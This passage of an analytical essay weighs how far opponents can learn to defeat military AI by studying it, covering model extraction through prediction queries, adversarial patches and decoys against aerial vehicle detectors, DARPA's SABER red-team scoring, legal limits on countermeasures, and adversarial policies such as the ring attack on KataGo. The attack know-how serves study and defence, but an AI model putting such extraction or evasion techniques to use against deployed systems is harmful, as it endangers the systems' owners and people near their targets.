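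Suppose the prices on Monday are 1 for the first drone and 2 for the second, and the radar gives them 20 and 40 per cent of its time, at a total cost of 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. On Tuesday the drones swap manoeuvres, so the prices become 2 and 1, and the radar gives them 40 and 20 per cent, which again costs 1. Tuesday's split would have cost only 0.8 on Monday, so Monday's choice implies that the radar's objective ranks Monday's split higher. But Monday's split would have cost only 0.8 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's choice implies the reverse. No fixed objective that always favours more time on a target can produce both choices.

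The general version covers any number of occasions. Write αₖ for the list of prices on occasion k and βₖ for the radar's response. Afriat's theorem states that a fixed objective can explain all the responses if, and only if, there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that, for every pair of occasions k and s,

φₛ − φₖ − λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ) ≤ 0.

Here φₖ is the value that the radar's decision rule assigns to its response on occasion k, and λₖ is the value a small increase in budget would have added, per unit of budget. Standard linear-programming software can check whether any φₖ and λₖ satisfy the inequalities. With 50 occasions there are 100 unknowns and about 2,500 inequalities, which a laptop can handle easily. An equivalent condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, rules out loops of contradictory choices of any length, including two-choice loops like the Monday and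 Tuesday example.

If the numbers exist, they also give an objective that fits the data, in which the value of a response β is the smallest of the quantities φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(β − βₖ) across all occasions. Many other objectives fit equally well because, as Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, choices reveal only a ranking, and any function that ranks the options in the same order will fit. An opponent can still make predictions from the whole set of objectives. For a planned manoeuvre, it lists every response that would be consistent with the earlier data, and the radar should pick one of them unless its objective has changed. With only a few past occasions, the list may be too long to be useful.

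In noise-free simulations with 50 manoeuvres, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that radars with three different objectives all passed the test, while a radar that responded at random failed it with high probability. They then added noise, with 20 occasions and three targets. Once the noise was large enough, the test could not distinguish an optimising radar from a random one. Before the manoeuvres were tuned, the test misclassified random radars as optimising nearly every time. After 200 rounds of tuning, it did so about 20 per cent of the time. The tuning used thousands of simulated trials, so a real opponent would have to do it on a computer and rely on its own assumptions about the noise and about how a random radar behaves.

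Passing the test shows that the radar's responses fit some fixed objective, but it doesn't identify that objective. Passing is also easy if the opponent's manoeuvres barely vary, because responses to nearly identical manoeuvres seldom contradict each other. A radar designed with probing in mind can also give deliberately misleading responses, a possibility that Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave out of their model.

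All of this radar research is mathematics and simulation, but the American armed forces are interested in it. The Air Force's research office funded the 2019 work, and two of Baba's co-authors work at the US Army Research Laboratory.

### Copying a model by querying it

Model extraction builds a copy of a system from its inputs and outputs, without inferring the system's goals. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that this attack was practical in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Amazon and a smaller company, BigML, were then selling access to models over the internet. A customer sent an input and received a label with a precise confidence score, and these scores were enough to reconstruct many of the models.

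The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a confidence p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, so each query provides one linear equation in the unknown weights and b. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are normally enough to solve for all of them.

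Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts to use as targets. They copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Using only the labels, without the confidence scores, they could still reach more than 99 per cent agreement for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. A battlefield opponent has only labels at best, because it can see whether a battery fires but not the confidence score inside the battery's computer.

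Later attacks have needed fewer queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tried 180 ways of copying each of three image classifiers, using only the labels they returned and between 1,000 and 45,000 queries. The classifiers sorted small photographs into ten categories with 92 to 97 per cent accuracy. In earlier work, attackers with no real photographs to send had usually needed millions of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues sent pictures from an image generator and did about as well with a hundredth as many queries.

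Their copies reproduced the original's correct answers much better than its mistakes. That is good enough for a business that wants to resell someone else's model, but an army is looking for the mistakes, such as a truck that the recogniser misclassifies as a hedge. A copy that agrees with the original 95 per cent of the time may disagree on exactly those cases, so its agreement rate can overstate its military value.

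Oliynyk and colleagues found that attackers who copied a model by sending it simpler images than it had been trained on tended to overrate their copies. An opponent who has tested a captured recogniser only on parked trucks in daylight could make the same mistake.

### An intruder with limited time to watch

The copying experiments limited the attacker's queries but not its time, and let it choose every input. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (Ward, Bott and colleagues, 2025) studies an intruder who can only watch before acting and has little time. Robots patrol a building, and the intruder has to spend 30, 90 or 180 seconds at one of the patrol points without a robot arriving. The intruder has five minutes, 20 minutes or an hour in total, and gets one attempt.

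The intruder is a small neural network that starts every trial from random weights. At each moment it takes as input the position and movement of all the robots and how long each point has gone unvisited, and predicts whether an attack begun there and then would succeed. Each prediction is checked after 30, 90 or 180 seconds against whether a robot came. The difficulty is deciding when to stop learning and start looking for an opening. The program makes this switch once at least half the time has gone and its estimated chance of still finding an opening in the time left has fallen below 99.9 per cent.

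Ward and colleagues compared this learner with four other intruders. One attacked a random point at a random time. Another attacked the first point it saw a robot leave. A third used an earlier learning method that had done well when given six hours to learn. The fourth knew everything the robots would do, which set an upper limit on success, though no real intruder could know this when robots move at random. The tests covered four patrol methods, three maps and teams of one to twelve robots, with 50 hour-long simulated recordings of each combination, or 3,000 in all. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

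| Time available | Random | First point a robot leaves | Earlier learner | New learner | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 53% | 37% | 47% | 60% | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 53% | 37% | 51% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 52% | 38% | 56% | 76% | 97% |

The new learner closed about a sixth of the gap between random guessing and full knowledge in five minutes, about two-fifths in 20 minutes, and a little over half in an hour. It hardly improved after that, which Ward and colleagues attribute to having designed the network for short periods. The earlier learner did worse than random guessing in the two shorter periods, so an opponent who acts on a half-learned rule can be worse off than one who ignores the rule.

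The easiest patrol to beat was the one whose robots chose their next point at random. The new learner succeeded against it 74 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent against the best method, in which the robots share out the points by auction. Random guessing also worked better against the random patrol, succeeding 60 per cent of the time compared with 42 per cent against the auction, so the learner's higher success rate doesn't show that unpredictability is useless. Random movement left some points unvisited for long stretches, which helped every kind of intruder except the one that attacked where a robot had just left. The learner's lead over guessing was 14 percentage points against the random patrol, the same as against two of the other methods, and 22 against the auction. Even a robot that picks its next point at random has to travel there, so its present position shows which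 points it can't reach soon.

Ward and colleagues also recorded three real robots patrolling an office at random and replayed the recordings to the intruders. With 20 minutes available and a 90-second attack, the learner succeeded 84 per cent of the time and random guessing 72 per cent. There were only 25 recordings, so the learner succeeded on just three more than random guessing did. For 30-second attacks, the crude rule of going wherever a robot had just left worked every time, compared with 92 per cent for the learner.

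### Few, costly and uncontrolled trials

The main objection to the second premise is that laboratory attackers have advantages that a battlefield opponent mostly lacks. The smallest budget that Oliynyk and colleagues tried was 1,000 queries. If each query were a drone sent at a battery that shoots down 80 per cent of them, the opponent would lose 800 drones to get the worst copy in the study. Even in the 16 approaches that distinguish rule A from rule B, it would lose about 13 drones.

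Battlefield trials are uncontrolled. Commanders send drones where they expect them to survive, so their flight logs have few entries from the places where an air-defence battery is most dangerous. Weather, crews and ammunition change from night to night, and after a software update, older entries may reflect a rule that is no longer in use.

The patrol intruder could see every robot all the time and could find out, without attacking, whether an attack on any point would have succeeded. An air force, by contrast, learns what happens on the routes it flies and very little about the others.

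I find this objection convincing against the idea that an opponent could copy a whole model by watching it fight.

It applies much less to narrow questions. An opponent who knows from brochures or wreckage that a battery follows one of a few rules needs tens of trials rather than thousands, and a busy system can provide them quickly. The Russian V2U drone flew 30 to 50 sorties a day, so Ukrainian observers who saw every one clearly could have collected 16 observations in a day and 160 in less than a week. With noise and rare situations like those in the earlier example, they would have needed 450 observations, which would have taken nine to 15 days.

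Opponents who capture a drone's image recogniser in working order can test it without losing anything. At ten images a second, engineers could run 45,000 pictures through it in 75 minutes, though they would not learn how crews choose the areas where they launch the drone. Opponents seldom capture a working air-defence battery, so they have to learn most of its decision rule by sending drones and missiles at it and losing many of them.

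## Turning knowledge of a system into a way to defeat it

An opponent may know that a drone's software attacks trucks on roads and still lose trucks to it. To stop the losses, the opponent has to find an input that defeats the rule, such as a view of a truck that the software does not recognise as one. It then has to produce that input in the field, on a real, muddy truck at dusk, whichever direction the drone comes from. The third premise of the erosion argument holds only if the opponent does both.

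Most research on fooling AI covers only how to find an input that fools the system. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) criticise this research for leaving out the steps a real attacker would have to take first. Their main example is a published attack on software that flags hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse has full access to the detection software. Even in the less demanding version, the attacker knows of about 25,000 record requests from a single week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Anyone in the hospital with that much access could bypass the software.

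Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to war. They assume that an opponent will normally have to change physical objects rather than images inside the owner's network, because an opponent who could alter those images could also do far more destructive things there.

Eykholt and colleagues point out that probing a model also takes many unusual queries, which its owner can notice and block. The owner loses this protection once an enemy obtains a drone, because enemy engineers can then test its model without the owner seeing their queries.

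### What extra knowledge was worth in the RAND experiment

The RAND experiment described earlier, from about 2021 and 2022, also tested three levels of attacker knowledge between white-box and black-box. Attackers at these levels used proxy models too. The pictures were only 32 pixels square, and the classifier labelled 73 per cent of them correctly without an attack.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
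|---|---|
| Weights, training data and design | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The classifier gave fewer than half as many correct answers against attackers with full knowledge of it as against attackers with none, so secrecy had some value. But attackers who knew nothing about the model could still cause 55 of the 65 percentage points of lost accuracy. An attacker who already had the training data and the design gained only two points by stealing the weights. A difference that small may be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from one model to another.

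They also suggest that the attacker with no knowledge may have done so well because the pictures were so alike that its proxy model closely matched the original. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to 20 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without the blurring. A recogniser trained on secret thermal images of particular vehicles could be harder to imitate.

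An attack that needs so little knowledge makes the third premise easier to satisfy, but the resulting loss may not be erosion. If an opponent could defeat a recogniser on its first day in service with a pattern based on guesswork, they didn't need to observe it first, and hiding the system until war would not have helped.

### The Jeep test

Zhang and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that disrupt recognition of an object when placed on or near it. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around high desert, with patches attached to it or lying along its route, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They then used three models to detect vehicles in the video, and the attacker had full knowledge of all three.

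When the researchers added the patches to images on a computer, detection fell almost to zero. In the desert, the patches could make a model mark the Jeep as two separate objects, but this stopped working when the drone was above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer pick out the pattern. Although two of the three models were trained on satellite pictures of towns and none had a category for Jeeps, all three located the Jeep in most frames when it had no patches.

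The study concluded that hiding something from surveillance at realistic distances would take a pattern at least the size of a football field, which is too large for anything that moves. It added that, at 30 frames a second, even a patch that worked on 99 frames in 100 would expose a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That figure assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but successive frames are nearly identical, so the exposures would probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

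The height limit matters less against attack drones, because they have to come close. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 100 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A patch that starts to work at that range has only that long to make the software lose its target, and the drone may hit the vehicle anyway.

### Printed patterns in newer tests

Patches can also work from higher than 100 feet. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patches on or around three real cars and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). The detector's confidence that it had found a vehicle fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. The drop is large but does not always hide the car. For example, a detector that normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5 would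 miss the car at 20 per cent of its normal score (0.18) but still report it at 75 per cent (0.68).

Woo and Lee gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, a 2018 design. In digital images, patches around the car reduced the detector's confidence most, but outdoors a patch on the roof generally did better. An opponent with a perfect copy of the owner's model would therefore still have to test its countermeasure on real vehicles.

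In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) used simulation to measure the effect of viewing height. They put a printable decal two metres across on vehicle roofs and tested it on a model that labels every pixel of an image. Viewed from almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent from 30 to 40 metres, and 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, which is typical for their set-up, the decal is only about 36 pixels wide.

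Their results also show how much less effective an attack can become between the discovery of an input and its use. When they fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 views, every pattern succeeded, but a single printable pattern meant for all vehicles and heights succeeded in 42 per cent of the same views. An army painting a truck has to rely on the single pattern because it can't choose where the drone will be.

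The single pattern's success rate also depended heavily on the model, ranging from 1 to 88 per cent at similar viewing angles. The highest rates came from a model that Shrestha and colleagues had not designed the decal to defeat, though they treat that model's results as unusual. An opponent who does not know which model it faces could therefore succeed often or almost never.

Some tests look more impressive than they are. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100 per cent success rate in a physical test, but the test used only a few images of an 18-centimetre model vehicle in front of projected scenes. Shrestha and colleagues photographed their decal on two die-cast vehicles and detected no effect. They say their test was too small to be conclusive, because it could not rule out a success rate of up to 13 per cent and the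 simulation had predicted 12 per cent.

Printed patches have worked best at hiding people. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that they hid people from detectors fairly consistently in 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. A person near a camera fills far more of the picture than a truck does from a surveillance drone, so the result may apply more to a sentry camera or a drone hunting infantry at close range than to a surveillance drone. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that physical patches performed erratically, partly because of lighting and losses in the camera.

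### SABER

None of these tests attacked a fielded military system. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has set up a programme to do that, called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield AI remain largely unknown.

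The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes two nine-month series of exercises. A red team, which plays the enemy, first tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle and later tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. It can combine physical objects with hacking and jamming, as long as they affect the AI. Each series has four experiments, and the red team's score in each is

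R = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

Here P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and the red team slows it to 10, so P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5, R is 2. If the team later slows the vehicle to 5 kilometres an hour for the same time and cost, P falls to 0.25 and, with equal weights, R rises to 2.4. This 20 per cent increase is the standard for the third experiment, and the goal for the fourth is 40 per cent.

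Counting time and cost makes this a better test of the third premise than a success rate alone, because a countermeasure that takes a year to build may be useless in war. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will get different amounts of information about its target, from white-box access down to a level called "hidden-box". In effect, the exercises will repeat RAND's knowledge experiment on working machines. The red team will also learn from one assessment to the next. However, the programme does not cover improving the defenders' systems, so the scores will not show how long a countermeasure keeps working once the owner responds.

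Bastian also expects to find weaknesses outside the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists the surroundings, sensors and data links among the places where an enemy could interfere.

SABER is still at an early stage. DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million for the work in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

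### Covers, noise and decoys

Printed patches work partly because they cover the vehicle. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, any object of the same size would have produced between half and nine-tenths of the decal's apparent success against detectors. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a roof patch without a specially designed pattern cut average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 56 to 20 per cent. Adding the designed pattern cut it to 6 per cent, so about seven-tenths of the loss required no knowledge of the model. The pattern mattered more by their other measure, the detector's confidence, which fell by 73 per cent with the pattern and 29 per cent without it.

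The RAND study found that crude methods worked even better against sound-recognition software. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that correctly identified speakers of Mandarin Chinese 82 per cent of the time. A sophisticated attack, which adds static too faint for a listener to notice, cut this to 70 per cent. Ordinary static cut it to 56 per cent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software. But that attack also stopped working when the researchers sent it over a radio, which added so much noise that transcription failed even on unaltered recordings.

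These results fit the view of Zhang and colleagues that cheaper methods are often more effective, but cheap methods also have drawbacks. In a simulation with radar images, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a recogniser's average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the recogniser restored nearly all of the lost precision, and on a real battlefield the reflectors' bright spots would show a human analyst where to look.

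Ordinary camouflage can help by hiding a vehicle's type, even when the vehicle itself is easy to see. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 303 photographs of military vehicles under foliage, nets and multispectral covers. Most are close-ups from the ground, so the vehicles are still easy to locate, but the camouflage hides the details that distinguish one type from another. Whether this protects a vehicle depends on how the drone selects targets. It may be enough to protect a howitzer from a drone that attacks only howitzers, but it makes no difference if the drone attacks every vehicle it finds.

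Decoys, by contrast, give the system something to attack. Suppose an army parks 30 decoys among 10 real trucks, and drones come across them in random order. If a pilot recognises 24 of the decoys and attacks everything else, 10 in every 16 attacks, or 63 per cent, are on real trucks. If recognition software chooses the targets and accepts every decoy, only 10 in every 40 attacks, or 25 per cent, are on real trucks. Decoys would waste some attacks in both cases, but the gap between 63 and 25 per cent arises because the software accepts decoys that a pilot would recognise.

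When a drone attacks a decoy, its owner can also get a picture of the mistake to use for training. There is no such record of a truck that the software overlooks, so concealment may work for much longer before the owner notices.

### When an ordinary trick exploits familiarity

People used covers, smoke and decoys long before AI. An opponent who uses them, or nets like those over Ukrainian roads, is exploiting knowledge of an AI system only if they chose them because of how that system behaves and would not have used them in the same way against a human pilot.

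Thick smoke and nets hinder a drone whether a pilot or software is flying it. But suppose an army notices that one drone's software abandons a target after losing sight of it for two seconds, while a pilot would keep flying towards the same spot. If the army then starts using short bursts of smoke that would not stop a pilot, it is exploiting the software.

The same applies to routes. If the Russian designer Kuzyakin is right that Ukraine's Hornet drone searches along roads stored in its map, trucks could avoid some Hornets by driving across the fields beside the road. Drivers who leave the road for that reason are exploiting the drone's decision rule, and they can do so without knowing anything about its image recogniser. If they left the road because of mines instead, the Hornet would lose just as many targets, but the drivers wouldn't be exploiting its decision rule.

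This broader view makes the third premise much more plausible than the experiments with printed patches suggest. An opponent that can find a time, place or disguise that the system handles badly doesn't need a pattern that confuses a neural network. It can also try these options one at a time and keep whatever works. The methods that work may still hinder the opponent badly, since trucks that cross fields travel slowly and get stuck in mud.

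### What the law of war allows

The legal scholar Kwik (2024) writes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* that the law of war generally treats countermeasures against AI as lawful ruses, as it does smokescreens and jammers. The main text, Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses but bans perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy after falsely leading them to believe that the law protects you. The Protocol also bans using civilians as human shields.

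Knowing how a system works can tempt an opponent to use illegal methods against it. If a drone's software never attacks vehicles marked with a red cross, painting red crosses on ammunition trucks would defeat it, but this would be an illegal misuse of the emblem even if nobody died as a result. If the software does not fire near buses, driving the trucks among buses full of civilians to protect the trucks would be human shielding, which is also illegal.

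The law is less clear about countermeasures that redirect fire. Kwik imagines an army that tricks an enemy's autonomous weapon into mistaking handbags for rifles near a busy market, so that the weapon fires at shoppers instead of soldiers. If a hacker took control of the weapon and aimed it at the market, the hacker would clearly be the attacker. But when a misleading pattern causes the mistake, the owner's system still chooses the target, and the owner may have had no way to notice the pattern. Each side could then accuse the other of carrying out the attack.

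Kwik proposes deciding such cases by whether the side using the countermeasure could foresee that it would send fire towards civilians. If so, the countermeasure may itself count as an attack, and the main duty to take precautions may pass to that side. Otherwise the duty stays with the system's owner, because an enemy's use of countermeasures does not reduce an attacker's obligations. Kwik's proposal is not settled law.

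Under such a test, the more an opponent learns about a system, the harder it becomes to deny responsibility. An army that puts out decoys without knowing how the enemy's drones choose targets might plausibly say it did not expect the drones to hit nearby houses. That would be much harder to believe from an army that had tested a captured recogniser on thousands of pictures and knew what the drones would attack instead of a truck.

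## Game-playing AI that people and programs learned to beat

Measuring how much an opponent gains by studying a system is much easier in games than in war. The owner of a game-playing program can leave it unchanged for months while people play it repeatedly under fixed rules, and anyone can count the wins. If people start to beat it, they have either become better players or learned something about the program.

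Most of the programs described here learned by self-play. They played a huge number of games against copies of themselves, and training adjusted their weights to favour the kind of play that won.

### OpenAI's Dota 2 programs

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. In August 2017 the AI company OpenAI tested a program that played a one-on-one version. It beat two leading professionals 10–0 and 6–0. The second, known as Sumail, called it unbeatable, although he won two of three games against the previous day's version. OpenAI then set the program up at the game's main tournament, where players played more than 1,000 games against it, trying to beat it by any means.

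OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three ways players beat its program. Some players bought two items that made their hero faster than the program's at the start, which gave them an early kill and a lead. Others lured the program's computer-controlled foot soldiers into chasing them around the map until its tower fell. A few very skilled players killed its hero early on by landing several difficult attacks in quick succession, which is closer to playing well than to exploiting a blind spot. The post gives no count of the players' wins, so it is unclear how much practice each method took.

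OpenAI expected these tricks to be easy to fix. Earlier that week a professional had won a game by buying a healing item unusually early, and the company then added that purchase to the program's training.

OpenAI's five-a-side program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions 2–0 on 13 April 2019. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one program, so it let the public play the new one from 18 to 21 April to see whether they could beat that too. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of them. That figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent.

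Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, and one of them won ten, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 teams had 32 wins, so at most four of them can have won more than once. Engadget's further claim that three of them won three in a row does not fit these totals. The team with ten wins may have found a repeatable weakness, or it may have been very good. GamesBeat reports that most of the players who beat the program held the game's top rank. They had little time to study it, although one person played for nearly 30 hours.

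A later program beat OpenAI Five far more reliably. Berner and colleagues trained a new version from scratch for two months, and it won more than 98 per cent of its games against the original. It had learned by playing itself, so it won because it played better, not because it knew how the original played.

### How a program learned to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, which anyone can download, was the strongest public Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

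In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could feed any position into KataGo's network and use the moves the network favoured to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against the latest version, which did not look ahead at first but looked further ahead as training continued.

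The first attacker used a simple trick to get KataGo, playing without looking ahead, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program and found a much deeper weakness.

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before it loses the stones. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. It also won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, or about six years on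 a single graphics processor.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it.

### From KataGo to other Go programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

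The attacking program did badly against Go programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, partly because it kept planning for the replies KataGo would have made. People adapted better, with Pelrine beating Leela Zero by hand and other players using ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The idea behind the attack transferred much better than the program that discovered it. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could develop an attack on a program that is free to download and then use it against one that is not. An army could likewise use a commercial image recogniser as a proxy for the one in an enemy drone.

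### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, adding about half as much computing as they had already used, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

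*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo with this repair and tried two more defences. In the first, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second was a Go program built around a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers tried this in case KataGo was failing because its usual network builds up its view of the board from small patches. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defence.

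| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
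| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from taking a stone back.

The defences helped, especially when the program had more time to look ahead. The ring attack won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, but only 27 per cent when the program used 65,536 visits (search steps) per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. But the repaired programs mostly learned to handle the rings they had seen, and still failed on rings of another size or with different stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player. The vision transformer also lost, so KataGo's usual type of network is not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues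 suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself has little reason to explore positions it would never choose.

Stopping a known attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. But the separately trained attacker needed less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the program it attacked, because nearly all of that computing had gone into learning Go before the program learned to defend itself.

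### AlphaDogfight

On 20 August 2020, DARPA ended its AlphaDogfight Trials with five simulated gun fights between F-16s. Falco, a program from the company Heron Systems, flew one aircraft, and a US Air Force instructor pilot with the call sign Banger flew the other. Falco won all five fights. The rules barred Falco from learning during the event, but the pilot was free to adapt.

Banger lost the first four fights quickly. In the fifth, the pilot used hard turns to put distance between the aircraft, which delayed defeat but never produced a shot on target, according to Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*. According to a news article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Banger lasted longer in each round. The pilot seems to have become better at surviving, but not at hitting Falco.

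Banger also took the last fight down to the minimum altitude. Falco's lead developer told Aviation Week's *DARPA* that Heron's earlier agents had hit this floor in almost half of defensive situations, and thought Banger was trying to exploit the habit. Heron had already trained it out, so if the developer is right, Banger was relying on knowledge of an earlier version.

Five fights are too few to show whether a pilot could learn to beat Falco. A pilot with a 45 per cent chance of winning each fight would lose all five about one time in 20. Falco was beatable, since it had died 16 times while scoring 213 kills against other programs, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

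The trial also favoured the program. Falco received the exact position of both aircraft, and neither side had to follow the separation rules that shape pilots' habits in training. Verdict reported a warning from DARPA's programme manager that Falco might have been exploiting an oddity in the simulation. If so, distribution shift alone could erase its advantage in a real aircraft.

Since then, researchers have built better agents and more ways to fly against them. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents against earlier versions of themselves. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj and Schneider, 2025) connects trained agents to a widely used defence simulator so that people can fight them. The Brazilian Air Force's simulator also lets pilots fly in the scenarios it uses for AI agents, according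 to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026). With tools like these, pilots could fly hundreds of fights against one unchanged agent, but no results from such tests appear to be public.

### Programs that stayed ahead in 2025 and 2026

Two newer programs have kept their lead over determined opponents for weeks or months. One plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-game series meant to give Pim Niemeijer, the game's most decorated player, a chance to find the program's weaknesses. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to his play, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for each win. He won one game, drew four and lost 15.

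The other AI plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, left one version unchanged on the public ladder for two months from 8 April 2026, with every game open to view. It won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. One of the two strongest human players won 67 of 256 games against it, including a few played after the two months. The second won 17 of 42 games during the two months and one of eight afterwards. If the second player had been learning to beat the AI, their share of wins would have risen rather than fallen, although eight games are too few to prove much.

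These results are good evidence against the idea that a fixed program soon becomes easy for people to beat. They are much weaker evidence that the programs have no serious weakness, because neither test used another program to search for one, and KataGo also looked secure until someone tested it that way.

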